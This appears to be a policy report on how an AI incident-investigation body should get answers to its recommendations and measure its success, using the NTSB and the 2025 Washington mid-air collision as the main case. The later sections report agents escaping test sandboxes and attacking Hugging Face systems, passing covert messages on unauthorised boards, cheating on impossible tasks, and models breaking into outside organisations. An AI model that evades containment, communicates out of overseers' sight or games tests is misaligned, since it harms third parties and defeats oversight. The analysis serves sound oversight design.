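In March 2025 the NTSB issued interim ("urgent") recommendations to close part of a helicopter route beside the airport and restrict traffic near two runways. The FAA quickly closed that part of the route, and it wrote the restrictions into a rule the following January. Years earlier, after an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter, a working group had suggested moving or removing the route, but the FAA did neither (Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*). The NTSB's advice was similar, but this time the FAA had to respond under national scrutiny.

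The NTSB had less success with Congress that December. A clause in the annual defence bill would let military helicopters train near Washington in conditions like those before the collision, and Homendy asked Congress to remove it (AVweb's *NTSB Warns Congress Over DCA Airspace Provision*). Congress passed the bill with the clause still in it. That month, the Senate also unanimously passed the ROTOR Act, which would repeal the clause and require ADS-B In by the end of 2031 on aircraft that must already carry ADS-B Out.

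The NTSB finished its investigation on 27 January 2026 with 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It asked the FAA to require ADS-B In receivers with audible alerts, and the Pentagon to do the same for military aircraft, but it could not order either to comply.

Cost was the main objection in the House of Representatives. Sam Graves, who chairs its transport committee, said the requirement would burden owners of small planes. Homendy answered that portable receivers can cost as little as $400, and that American Airlines had fitted 298 airliners for around $50,000 each (Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Chair Testifies Before Senate Commerce Committee on DCA Crash Investigation*). The Pentagon then withdrew its support, citing security risks and its budget. A day later the House voted 264–133 for the ROTOR Act (Fox 5 DC's *What is the ROTOR Act?*), one vote short of the two-thirds its fast-track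 procedure required.

House leaders said their own bill, the ALERT Act, addressed all 50 recommendations. The first draft left the FAA to decide through a rulemaking which collision-warning technology aircraft should carry (Roll Call's *Panels unveil aviation safety text as House sets vote on Senate bill* (2026)). Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) wrote to the sponsors on 26 February that they could not support the bill, and the NTSB published a side-by-side comparison of the bill with its own recommendations.

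The sponsors met the NTSB over the following weeks and rewrote the bill. In its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026), the NTSB said the actions in the new text would address its recommendations "when completed". The House passed the bill in April by 396 votes to 10. The NTSB had no vote, but its public judgement of whether the text matched the evidence got the bill changed within a month. But the largest US pilots' union objected that the bill did not require a full ADS-B In system on airliners (AVweb's *House Committee Advances ALERT Act*), and the ROTOR Act's Senate sponsors opposed it. Each chamber had passed a bill with almost no dissent, but the law had not changed.

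### What the FAA answered

The NTSB had sent its recommendations to the FAA on 17 February, so the 90 days ended on 18 May. The next day, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, appeared before a Senate subcommittee. He "concurred" with the NTSB's findings, the Miami Herald reported, and called the airspace around the airport "a bad design". He said the FAA was working on 19 of the 35 recommendations addressed to it (the NTSB later counted 33). Senator Maria Cantwell asked him to state for the record whether he planned to carry out each one, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Maria Cantwell Q&A* (2026). The law had required a written answer to that question by the day before the hearing.

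The FAA had done a good deal without a new law. *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator* describes a national order of March 2026 under which controllers in busy airspace can no longer rely on helicopter and aeroplane pilots to see and avoid each other, and must use radar to keep the aircraft a set distance apart. The order deals with much of the same danger as ADS-B In, but it gives pilots no independent warning if a controller makes a mistake.

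Six months after finishing its investigation, the NTSB could only complain in public. Its chairwoman wrote on 27 July that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the safety gaps, and that Congress had left for its summer break without a final bill (Homendy 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

On 14 September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies unacceptable. The NTSB uses that label when an agency disagrees, offers an alternative that would not solve the problem, or takes too long. In its reply on ADS-B In, the FAA did not say whether it would write a rule. Bedford had said in July that he could proceed without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers (Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*).

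The FAA has a partial defence. American agencies have to consider public comments before they adopt most rules, so promising the result in advance could expose a rule to a legal challenge. But the statute only requires the Secretary to say whether he intends "to carry out procedures to adopt" the recommendation, and he could start those procedures without promising to adopt it.

On 17 November House and Senate negotiators announced an agreement in principle to require ADS-B In on civil aircraft. They had not settled the rules for military aircraft (AVweb's *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*), and two days later they still had no text to publish (AviationPros' *Lawmakers Advance Aviation Safety Legislation, Amid FAA Funding Debacle*). Both bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a final version. If Congress passes one and keeps the 2031 deadline in both bills, the equipment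 will arrive up to 23 years after the NTSB first asked for it.

Taking a refused recommendation to the legislature brings in a body with more power, but also more opponents. The FAA could have required ADS-B In on civil aircraft without Congress. Once the question reached Congress, a disagreement about military helicopters also held up the rule for airliners. Investigators should therefore write recommendations that a legislature can adopt one at a time.

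### Who must answer for AI

An AI oversight body would have to send many of its recommendations to companies, so its founding law cannot copy the duty to answer NTSB recommendations unchanged. The table lists suggested respondents and deadlines. The deadlines are judgements, and they are shorter for developers than for regulators because developers can change their practices without a rulemaking.

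| Situation | Who must answer | What the reply must settle |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient is a developer | Its chief executive, within 30 days | Whether the company will act, on which models, and by when |
| One agency has authority | The head of that agency, within 60 days | Whether it will start the procedure, and its timetable |
| Several agencies have authority | Each of them, within 60 days | What each will do, with one agency publishing a joint timetable |
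| No agency has authority | In the US, the Commerce Secretary, within 60 days | What the government can do now, and which powers it lacks |

One precedent is the Chemical Safety Board, which can order anyone who produces or handles extremely hazardous substances to answer its questions in writing by a date it sets. An AI law should make clear that such orders also cover what a developer has done about a recommendation, and should make it an offence to knowingly give a false answer.

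Developers may object that the government cannot force them to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they handle categories such as hate speech. A duty to state facts, such as whether the company will make a change and when, would be easier to defend than a duty to give its opinion of the recommendation. The requirement to give reasons for a refusal is most open to challenge. If a court struck it down, the body could still publish the refusal and use its subpoena power to find out how the company made the decision.

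When no agency has authority over a problem, officials can truthfully say that a recommendation is not addressed to them. Naming a default recipient who must respond prevents this. The Commerce Secretary, who already oversees the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could be that recipient. A written admission from the Secretary that nobody can make developers preserve their logs, for example, would show Congress what power is missing.

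When several agencies share authority, each can wait for the others to act. The NTSB partly avoided this by sending the FAA and the Pentagon separate recommendations about the same equipment. An AI body could ask CISA to change how it handles incident reports and NIST to change its testing guidance, instead of asking "the government" to improve both. Congress probably cannot order state officials to answer a federal body, but it could make replying a condition of a grant.

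### What recipients may withhold

Developers will have good reason to keep parts of some replies private. The Chemical Safety Board's law offers a reasonable test, under which a company must satisfy the board that publication would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position. Even a successful claim does not authorize withholding the material from Congress.

The nuclear facilities board shows how to handle secrecy inside government. Twice a year, the board and the Energy Secretary must each tell congressional committees about any written requests for information that the Secretary has refused. An AI oversight body could use the same method for classified incidents.

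The public should always be able to see the recipient's name, the date of its reply, whether it accepted or refused the recommendation, and the date by which it promised to act. A developer can disclose these facts without revealing how it trains its models. If a recommendation is classified, the body should at least publish how many classified recommendations are unanswered.

### Who tells the legislature

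The body should report refusals itself, because a recipient has little reason to publicize them. Until 2024, the Secretary of Transportation had to send Congress a yearly report on the regulatory status of certain recommendations. Under an older version of the U.S. Code's *Secretary of Transportation's responses to safety recommendations*, the NTSB told two committees if the report did not arrive and sent them comments on it if it did. Congress repealed these requirements in May 2024, eight months before the collision near Washington. A yearly report on airline recommendations is still required, but the Secretary writes it.

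An AI oversight body should send each recommendation to the recipient and the responsible committees at the same time, as the Chemical Safety Board must. If the recipient misses a deadline, the body should tell the committees the next day. A reply that neither accepts nor refuses should count as a refusal, a rule that would have dealt with the FAA's answer on ADS-B In months earlier. After a refusal, the body should reaffirm or revise its advice, as the nuclear board does, and the recipient should have 30 days to decide again.

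A legislature can also require itself to respond. Its rules could require a committee to hold a hearing on each final refusal within 60 days or publish its reasons for not holding one. A majority could change or ignore the rule, but members would have to do so openly. In the EU, the committee would be in the European Parliament.

Sending severe cases to the head of government, as the nuclear board's law requires, is less certain to help. The President might ignore the evidence, particularly if the report criticises his own AI policy. But he would have to give Congress his reasons, and nobody could later claim that the warning had reached only junior officials. A temporary power to halt dangerous activity would still be necessary, because harm could happen before he replied.

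### Signs of paper compliance

Paper compliance means meeting the wording of a recommendation, or of the duty to respond, without removing the danger. Investigators can often recognise it from the replies.

- The recipient answers a different question. Asked about ADS-B In, the FAA described its reviews of helicopter routes. The reviews were useful, but they did not put a warning in any cockpit.
- It agrees with the findings and stops there. "We concur" is a statement about the past.
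- It claims to have addressed everything, but leaves the main decision for later, as the first ALERT draft did with the choice of technology.
- It keeps rewriting the plan. The Energy Department reached a fifth revision of its plan for a recommendation from 2001, and the revision proposed further delays. The nuclear board demanded a report within 60 days on the risks of those delays (DNFSB's *Board Issues a Reporting Requirement for a Report from DOE*).
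- It counts work in progress as results. "Working on 19 of 35" could describe 19 repairs or 19 meetings.

AI developers would have further options. A company could withdraw the model named in a recommendation and release a successor with the same fault. It could adopt a policy that its engineers do not follow, or install a monitor that raises alerts nobody reads. It could also train the model to pass the one test investigators described.

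The body should close a recommendation only after it has seen evidence that the change is in use. If it advised a developer to stop agents from reaching the internet during tests, it should ask for the network logs of recent tests that it selects itself, and have its own staff try to reach the internet from the test environment. It should also be able to reopen the recommendation when the developer releases a new model, because the fix may not have carried over.

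## Judging whether the body works

A legislature that funds an oversight body will eventually ask whether the body has made anyone safer. Most bodies answer with some version of an acceptance rate, the share of closed recommendations that recipients carried out to the body's satisfaction. The rate is easy to calculate and usually makes the body look good, but it is a poor measure of how much danger the body removed.

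### How four bodies count

The NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable in 2025 and 12 as unacceptable, according to its *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. That is an acceptance rate of 90%. For the FAA alone, the rate was 60%, with nine closed as acceptable and six as unacceptable. Another 60 recommendations to the FAA were still open at the end of the year with replies that the NTSB considered unacceptable. These do not count against the rate until the NTSB gives up and closes them.

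By 2017 the Chemical Safety Board had closed 599 of its 788 recommendations (76%). That count includes recommendations that recipients refused or that no longer applied, so the share they accepted was lower.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) tracks each year's recommendations for a fixed period. By September 2025, agencies had fully implemented 77% of the recommendations it made in fiscal 2020, according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*. GAO staff must verify what an agency reports, and partial implementation does not count.

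The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, reports the share of her office's proposals that receive a positive reply, rather than the share that institutions act on. The latest rate, in the *Annual Report 2025*, is 72%. It covers cases closed in 2024 because institutions have up to six months to respond to some proposals. A year earlier, the office reported 82%.

| Body and period | Figure | What counts as success | Out of | Who decides |
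|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB, calendar 2025 | 90% | Closed as acceptable | Recommendations closed that year as acceptable or unacceptable | Board members, on staff advice |
| Chemical Safety Board, to 2017 | 76% | Closed for any reason | All recommendations ever issued | Board members, on staff advice |
| GAO, fiscal 2020 recommendations | 77% | Fully implemented within five years | All recommendations made that year | GAO staff, with a senior review |
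| European Ombudsman, cases closed in 2024 | 72% | Positive reply | All proposals in those cases | The Ombudsman's office |

Ranking these bodies by their percentages would be a mistake, because the same performance can produce different figures depending on how they are calculated. Suppose a body makes 100 recommendations. After five years, recipients have carried out 60, refused 10, promised to carry out another 20, and not answered the last 10. The body has closed the 70 that were carried out or refused. The NTSB's method, which divides acceptances by closures, gives 86%. The Ombudsman's method gives 80%, the Chemical Safety Board's closure rate is 70%, and GAO's method gives 60%.

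Even one body's figures can be hard to compare from year to year. GAO reported an implementation rate of 70% for fiscal 2024 and 77% for fiscal 2025, but both figures cover recommendations made in fiscal 2020. Between the two reports, GAO lengthened the time it allows for implementation from four years to five, because agencies were still acting on its advice in the fifth year. The increase reflects another year of work on the same recommendations and isn't evidence that agencies had become more responsive.

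GAO's separate tally for its work on overlapping federal programmes also stood at 77% by March 2026. But GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* counts partly addressed items in that figure, which falls to 72% without them.

The count also depends on the dates chosen. The NTSB closed 79 recommendations acceptably in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, compared with 113 in the calendar year that ended three months later. Both totals were far below the average of 188 a year for 2021 to 2025, so a rate of 90% coincided with fewer safety improvements than usual. The NTSB still had 1,143 open recommendations at the end of September. Closing them at the average pace would take about six years, even if the NTSB issued no new ones.

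Acceptance rates also leave out some of these bodies' best work. In May 2025 a light-rail vehicle failed to stop at a terminus in Norristown, Pennsylvania, and hit the barrier at the end of the track. While working with NTSB investigators, the operator cut the speed limit for trains approaching the ends of its lines from 15 mph to 5 mph. The NTSB calls such changes "safety actions", which can happen without a formal recommendation, and it counted 356 of them in 2025. The Ombudsman likewise persuades some institutions to settle a complaint before she proposes anything. A body that solves problems early may have fewer acceptances to report.

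### Asking for what recipients will accept

A body that expects legislators to judge it by its acceptance rate can raise the rate by asking for less. EU institutions accepted 72% of the European Ombudsman's proposals overall. They accepted 89% of her "solution proposals", which outline a way to settle a particular case, and 78% of her suggestions for improvement, so the rate for the third kind, formal recommendations, must have been below 72%. She could raise the overall rate by making fewer formal recommendations, even if no institution behaved any better.

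A cautious request is sometimes the right one. An informal solution may help a complainant months sooner, and an investigator gains nothing by demanding the impossible. But outsiders cannot tell from the acceptance rate whether a body chose its requests because they would be useful or because they were likely to be accepted. The nuclear facilities board's record of feasible recommendations is hard to interpret for the same reason.

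### Counting easy and hard advice alike

An acceptance rate gives minor and major recommendations equal weight. In March 2025 the federal pipeline regulator published a bulletin encouraging pipeline companies to adopt safety management systems. The NTSB had recommended the bulletin and lists it among the year's successes. That year the NTSB also closed a recommendation that the FAA put all air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards, and classified the FAA's response as unacceptable.

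The value of recommendations can vary widely, as GAO's estimates of the financial benefits of its work show. GAO recorded $62.7 billion in benefits for fiscal 2025, of which $16.6 billion came from tighter checks on one programme of pandemic loans to businesses. Congress has not adopted GAO's proposal to make Medicare pay equal rates for certain services wherever patients receive them, which GAO estimates could save $157 billion over ten years, according to FEDmanager's *GAO*. That averages about a quarter of GAO's 2025 total each year.

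The same problem arises with risk, though safety is harder to estimate than money. A hypothetical body might have made 100 recommendations and estimated how much each would reduce total risk.

| Recipient's decision | Recommendations | Share of the possible risk reduction | Average for each recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 80 | 40% | 0.5 percentage points |
| Refused | 20 | 60% | 3 percentage points |

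The acceptance rate is 80%, but recipients will achieve at most 40% of the possible risk reduction, and less if some repairs are incomplete or work less well than the investigators hoped. If the body persuaded recipients to accept five typical recommendations they had refused, its acceptance rate would rise only to 85%, while the maximum risk reduction would rise to 55%. A second body whose recipients accepted only the 20 difficult recommendations would have an acceptance rate of 20% but would have removed more of the risk.

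The refusals that matter most to outsiders may also concern access to information. In May the European Ombudsman closed an inquiry into the Commission's refusal to disclose a report on the social media platform X's compliance with EU digital rules. She had recommended that the Commission reconsider, but it did not, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission in refusing to disclose*. In her statistics, the Commission's refusal to follow that recommendation counts the same as a refusal that affects a single job applicant.

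### Treating slow acceptance as success

Positive train control automatically brakes a train before it can pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. In August 1969 two commuter trains collided head-on at Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The following year the NTSB asked the Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, to study an early form of automatic control. In 1990 the NTSB put positive train control on its first list of "most wanted" improvements.

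Congress acted after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, on 12 September 2008 and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been sending text messages. About five weeks later, President George W. Bush signed a law requiring positive train control on many main lines by the end of 2015. Congress later moved the deadline to 2018 and allowed extensions to 2020, and the railways finished in the last days of 2020. Over those five decades, the NTSB investigated about 150 accidents that the technology could have prevented. More than 300 people died in them.

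An acceptance rate would count this as a success and ignore the 50-year delay. But there were reasons for the delay besides any failure by the regulator. The equipment available in 1970 could not do what satellite positioning and digital radio later made possible. In 2010 the railroad agency estimated that the required system would cost about 20 times the value of its safety benefits, so the same money might have saved more lives elsewhere. A good measure should show how long the danger lasted so that readers can judge whether the wait was reasonable.

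In a 2006 study, the Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA issue a general standard on combustible dust and carry out targeted inspections. The study counted 281 dust fires and explosions between 1980 and 2005, which killed 119 workers. OSHA started an inspection programme in 2007 and revised it in 2023, but after 20 years it has still not issued the general standard. It dropped its work on a rule in 2017 and has since relied on the inspections and on narrower standards, such as one for grain handling. Counting the two recommendations equally would give one acceptance and one refusal, even though inspectors in most factories still have no rule written specifically for dust.

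A body can also look less effective than it is if its recommendations take years to have an effect. The European Ombudsman investigated the Commission's dealings with tobacco lobbyists in 2016 and praised the Commission in 2025 for adopting new safeguards. According to the Ombudsman's annual report, the acceptance rate records replies at one point in time and may miss long-term effects. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026) says that in March her office was finalising a study of how institutions had followed up her suggestions.

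### Did the advice make the difference?

Congress might have required automatic braking after Chatsworth even if the NTSB had never recommended it. More plausibly, the crash persuaded legislators to act, and they already knew what to require because of the NTSB's earlier work. Nobody can separate the two influences by studying one law. Air travel has become much safer since Congress created the NTSB, but engines, training and navigation have improved too, and we can't observe how safe it would have become without the NTSB.

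Independent fiscal councils assess a government's budget plans and forecasts but cannot change its taxes or spending. Economists have more data on these bodies because dozens of countries have set one up, at different times. Debrun and Kinda (2014), of the International Monetary Fund, linked stronger public finances and better forecasts to councils with features including independence from politicians, a role in checking forecasts, and a strong presence in public debate. Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2019) found that EU countries with councils had more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts, and complied better with fiscal rules.

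These studies compare countries with and without councils and adjust for other differences, such as economic growth. They cannot fully account for the possibility that governments already inclined to be careful are more likely to create a council. A 2013 EU law helps a little, because it required euro countries to have independent bodies monitoring their fiscal rules whether or not their governments wanted them. But the EU tightened its fiscal rules in the same period, and a debt crisis had just frightened governments and lenders. The research supports the claim that well-designed councils go together with more honest forecasts, but it is weaker evidence that their advice reduces deficits.

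Random selection gives better evidence of cause and effect. Starting in 2003, Brazil's federal auditors chose municipalities by public lottery, examined how they had spent federal money, and published the results. Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared places with and without an earlier audit and found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. They attributed most of the effect to officials' fear of legal and other penalties, and less to fear of losing an election. This is good evidence that investigation and publication can change conduct, at least where prosecution may follow. It is less certain that engineers who make honest mistakes would respond the same way as officials tempted to steal.

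An AI body could make a similar comparison by choosing by lottery which minor incidents to investigate, then tracking how often the same fault returned in each group. The groups would be small. With 20 incidents in each, and the fault returning in half of those not investigated, the comparison would be likely to detect an effect only if investigation cut the rate to about one in eight. Developers would also read the reports on each other's incidents, which would be good for safety but would make the two groups more alike.

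### Five measures for an AI body

A trial of this kind would take years, so the body also needs measures it can publish annually. The following five would be harder to inflate than an acceptance rate, which the body can raise by giving advice that is easy to accept.

The body should publish how many days it takes to issue its first interim recommendation after learning of an incident. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the NTSB took about six weeks. This number doesn't measure the quality of the advice, and a body could lower it by rushing out something trivial. The body should therefore also publish how many interim recommendations it later withdrew and in how many cases it issued none.

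The share of evidence requests that companies and agencies met in full and on time would show whether the body's legal powers work in practice, but it would not account for evidence that the investigators did not know to request. The researchers in the Hugging Face case found such a gap only by trying to trace a sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. An oversight body for AI should run a similar check and publish the result next to the share of requests met.

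Risk-weighted adoption would replace the simple acceptance rate. For each recommendation, the body needs three numbers:

- *w*, its share of the total risk reduction that the body's recommendations could achieve;
- *a*, the proportion of that benefit that the body has verified in practice, from 0 to 1;
- *t*, the proportion of the review period for which the change was in force.

The score is the sum of *w* × *a* × *t* over all the recommendations. In the invented example, the accepted recommendations account for 40% of the possible risk reduction. If they all worked fully but took effect on average halfway through a five-year review, the score would be 20%, even though the acceptance rate is 80%.

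This measure's weakness is that *w* is a guess. If the refused recommendations in the example carried 40% of the possible risk reduction instead of 60%, the most recipients could achieve would rise from 40% to 60%. For AI, estimates could easily be wrong by much more, and one safeguard against an engineered pathogen might outweigh everything else on the list. The body should set the weights before recipients reply, so that it cannot lower the weight of whatever they refuse. It should also publish a range and a separate score for irreversible harms.

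Another useful figure is the share of new incidents whose main cause the body had already described in a published report about a different developer. If test machines keep gaining internet access by mistake at one company after another, the industry is not learning from the reports. This measure would miss faults that nobody has seen before, and it could rise because companies had begun to report more honestly. It also depends on how broadly investigators define a cause, since almost every incident would look like a repeat under a category as wide as "poor monitoring".

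Finally, the body should list refusals that were followed by harm the recommended change would probably have prevented. The FAA's refusals to require ADS-B In before the 2025 collision would belong on this list. The list would give recipients a reason to think carefully before refusing, but it would miss the refusals that were right. If an infant died on a parent's lap in a survivable crash, the list would include the FAA's decision not to require child restraints, but not any deaths the decision prevented by keeping families off the roads. The body should therefore also list its own recommendations that proved unnecessary or harmful, though a warning about a rare disaster can be sound even if the disaster never happens. People outside the body should decide which cases belong on either list.

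Outsiders should check the other measures too, because the NTSB, the Chemical Safety Board, GAO and the Ombudsman all decide which of their own recommendations have succeeded. An AI body could publish every recommendation with its dates, replies and weights, so that anyone could recalculate the scores. A public auditor could also re-examine a random sample of closed recommendations each year. If the auditor checked 50 that the body had marked as carried out and found ten of the changes were not in use, readers would know to reduce the body's figure by roughly a fifth.

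## Where advice fails when AI moves faster than the investigation

A body with good powers and staff can still publish its advice too late to matter. The NTSB took about 12 months to report on the 2025 collision near Washington, and the FAA then had 90 days to reply. The advice still applied because airliners changed very little in those 15 months, but AI models change much faster.

Researchers often measure AI progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that pace, the time horizon would grow to eight times its starting length by the end of a 12-month investigation and about 13 times by the time the reply was due.

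Other estimates show slower progress. According to *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute estimated in February 2026 that the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks was 4.7 months, but two later models exceeded that trend. For software tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, or 165 days on METR's older set of tasks. The table applies each pace to the NTSB's timetable and to the 44 days between the end of the Hugging Face attack and the report by Wijk and colleagues.

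| Doubling time | Source | Growth in 44 days | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 15 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Anthropic, recent trend | 1.3 times | 8 times | 13 times |
| 131 days | METR, newer tasks | 1.3 times | 6.9 times | 11 times |
| 4.7 months | AISI, cyber tasks | 1.2 times | 5.9 times | 9.1 times |
| 165 days | METR, older tasks | 1.2 times | 4.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 7 months | Anthropic, earlier trend | 1.2 times | 3.3 times | 4.4 times |

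The six-week report was narrower than a full investigation. OpenAI and the researchers agreed terms only on 29 July, so the researchers did the work in four weeks, and they answered seven questions. The NTSB made 74 findings and also examined the regulator. Its first urgent recommendations after the collision also took about six weeks.

METR has argued for quick, narrow inquiries that give the public the basic facts, followed by deeper ones. The Decoder lists what the deeper ones would need, including searches of the training data for similar incidents and experiments that remove parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes. That work would probably take months.

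An investigation also can't start until someone notices the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, longer than the whole Hugging Face inquiry took.

### How far to trust the trend

The newest models are the hardest to measure. AISI's longest cyber task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even though AISI capped the amount of text it could process. Without the cap, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

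METR has the same difficulty. It warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure a model late or skip it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did much worse where success depended on judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

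METR's estimate of the doubling time seems more reliable than its estimate of any one model's time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too high or too low.

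However, equal multiples of task length do not always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, while longer tasks get steadily harder. According to Anthropic, its best model went from four-minute tasks in March 2024 to 90-minute tasks a year later, a 22-fold rise, and then to 12-hour tasks after another year, an eightfold rise. Much of the first rise fell within the range where difficulty varies little, so the smaller multiple may represent the larger gain.

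The most serious doubt is whether test results carry over to ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on real research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. That is fast improvement, but agents that fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks fall far short of the 12 hours that Anthropic quotes. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that real work is messier than the tests and that the gap is widening.

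The eightfold figure therefore roughly indicates how much longer test tasks will get, but it is a poor guide to how much more dangerous a model will be. Investigators would have a problem even at half the pace, because with a doubling time of eight months, the tasks would still be nearly three times as long when a 12-month investigation published its report.

### The model has been replaced

Speed could make advice useless in several ways, but weak law can also make it useless. We can tell these causes apart by asking whether the failure would remain if AI improved as slowly as aircraft do, and whether it would remain if investigators and regulators had the legal powers that are normal in aviation.

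The most obvious danger is that investigators finish their work on a model that nobody uses any more. METR recently spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, at least one while METR was at work. A model can also change while keeping the same name. AISI found that a later version of Mythos Preview could complete a simulated network attack that no model had completed before.

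Advice about a particular model can fail because AI development moves too fast. A recommendation to retrain the model or restrict its use may be out of date before the developer replies. The obstacle was different in the Hugging Face case, where the researchers could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. A legal right to test would have solved that problem at any pace of development.

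The best evidence against the worry that AI will outpace investigations is that the causes of these incidents seem to outlast the models. OpenAI's agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 6 July, OpenAI replaced the software store the agents were using with a fresh copy, which erased their messages. The next batch of agents started work on the evening of 7 July, and within about 20 hours some had found a way to leave messages again. Both an internal research model and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol took part.

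Wijk and colleagues also found that the test encouraged cheating. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken into by the required method, so many agents had an impossible task and looked for another way to pass. A newer model in the same environment would face the same impossible tasks and might be better at finding ways around them.

Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic's models broke into three outside organisations during tests dating back to April 2026, and Meta and Google also had containment failures in tests. Two of the failures involved the same contractor. Advice to check before each test that the agents cannot reach the outside world would have applied to all four companies, whichever model they were testing.

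Sharing lessons quickly could therefore have helped, but only if someone had noticed the problem and understood it. Anthropic did not disclose its three break-ins until 30 July, after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had seen its own agents exchanging messages in May but did not act on what it knew in time. Even so, a developer that hears of an escape elsewhere has a reason to search its own logs. GovAI points out that EU rules do not require developers to share such lessons routinely across the industry. This gap in the law would exist even if the technology moved more slowly.

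The parallel is limited because OpenAI's agents exploited flaws in software meant to isolate them, while Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments. Advice to check the isolation covers both cases, but the repairs are different. Investigators can expect general advice about testing, logging and supervision to last for years, but detailed advice about a model's behaviour to last only for months.

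### No regulator can act on the advice

Weak law explains most of this failure. The Chemical Safety Board has waited 20 years for a general standard on combustible dust, a hazard that has changed little in that time. Even if a perfect report on the Hugging Face attack had been published the next morning, no US federal agency could have made every developer check its test environments.

Federal officials have tried to fill the gap with requests. Hoefer recounts that in October the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to report any incident with one of their models at once and to repair the damage promptly. A week later, three agencies published practices that include finding an incident's root cause and strengthening controls before the system resumes work. These requests are sensible, but the practices are voluntary and the Force cannot make rules.

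Faster AI progress makes the gap harder to close. At the four-month pace, task length doubles six times during a two-year Congress, a 64-fold increase. Any bill that has not passed by the end of that Congress has to start again.

Legal authority does not guarantee a quick response either. The EU's AI Office has had the power to restrict and fine since 2 August, and OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the attack. Almost five months after the attack ended, the Commission had sent requests for information but had not announced formal proceedings. Some of that delay comes from the care a fair process needs, and some from doubt about whether the law covers internal research. A recommendation to the Commission would at least have reached someone with power to act on it, whereas an American investigator would have had no one with that power to advise.

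### The harm cannot be undone

The attack on Hugging Face developed within hours, too fast for any investigation to keep up. An agent had found working Hugging Face passwords on 10 July. Wijk and colleagues report that at about 04:40 UTC on 11 July, it found a way to make a Hugging Face server return unrelated data. By about 16:00, another agent was running its own commands on one of the company's production machines. By early morning on 12 July, agents had reached private databases and code.

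Aviation copes with accidents that are over in minutes, though, because the NTSB tries to prevent the next crash and the FAA can ground the fleet in the meantime. Hugging Face also recovered, because it cut off the agents on 13 July and could replace its passwords and repair its servers. For repairable harm like this, AI oversight lacks an official with the power to stop similar tests elsewhere while investigators look for the cause, and only the law can grant that power.

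Investigators learn from events, and some events do too much harm for that to be an acceptable way to learn. An excellent report on the release of an engineered pathogen would come too late, even if AI stopped improving that day and the investigators had stronger legal powers.

Speed matters in the period before such an event, when investigators have found a danger but the recipient has not yet dealt with it. Suppose the danger carries a 1% chance of irreversible harm each month. The chance of harm would be about 1.5% over the six weeks of the Hugging Face inquiry and about 14% over the NTSB's 15 months. If the monthly chance also doubled every four months, along with the length of task that AI can complete, the chance over 15 months would be roughly 50%. These risk figures are invented, and risk need not grow in step with task length, but they show why a delay that is tolerable in aviation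 might be too long for AI.

### Regulator and investigator depend on the developer

An oversight body is supposed to give a second opinion on the regulator's work. It cannot do this well if it and the regulator both get their expertise, data and tools from the company they are examining.

The Hugging Face researchers relied on OpenAI's own model to read the transcripts. The model's safety filters obstructed the work at first because the transcripts were full of hacking. OpenAI then gave the researchers access without those filters, which they call crucial. It also raised their processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. OpenAI was generous in both cases, but a company could also refuse such help.

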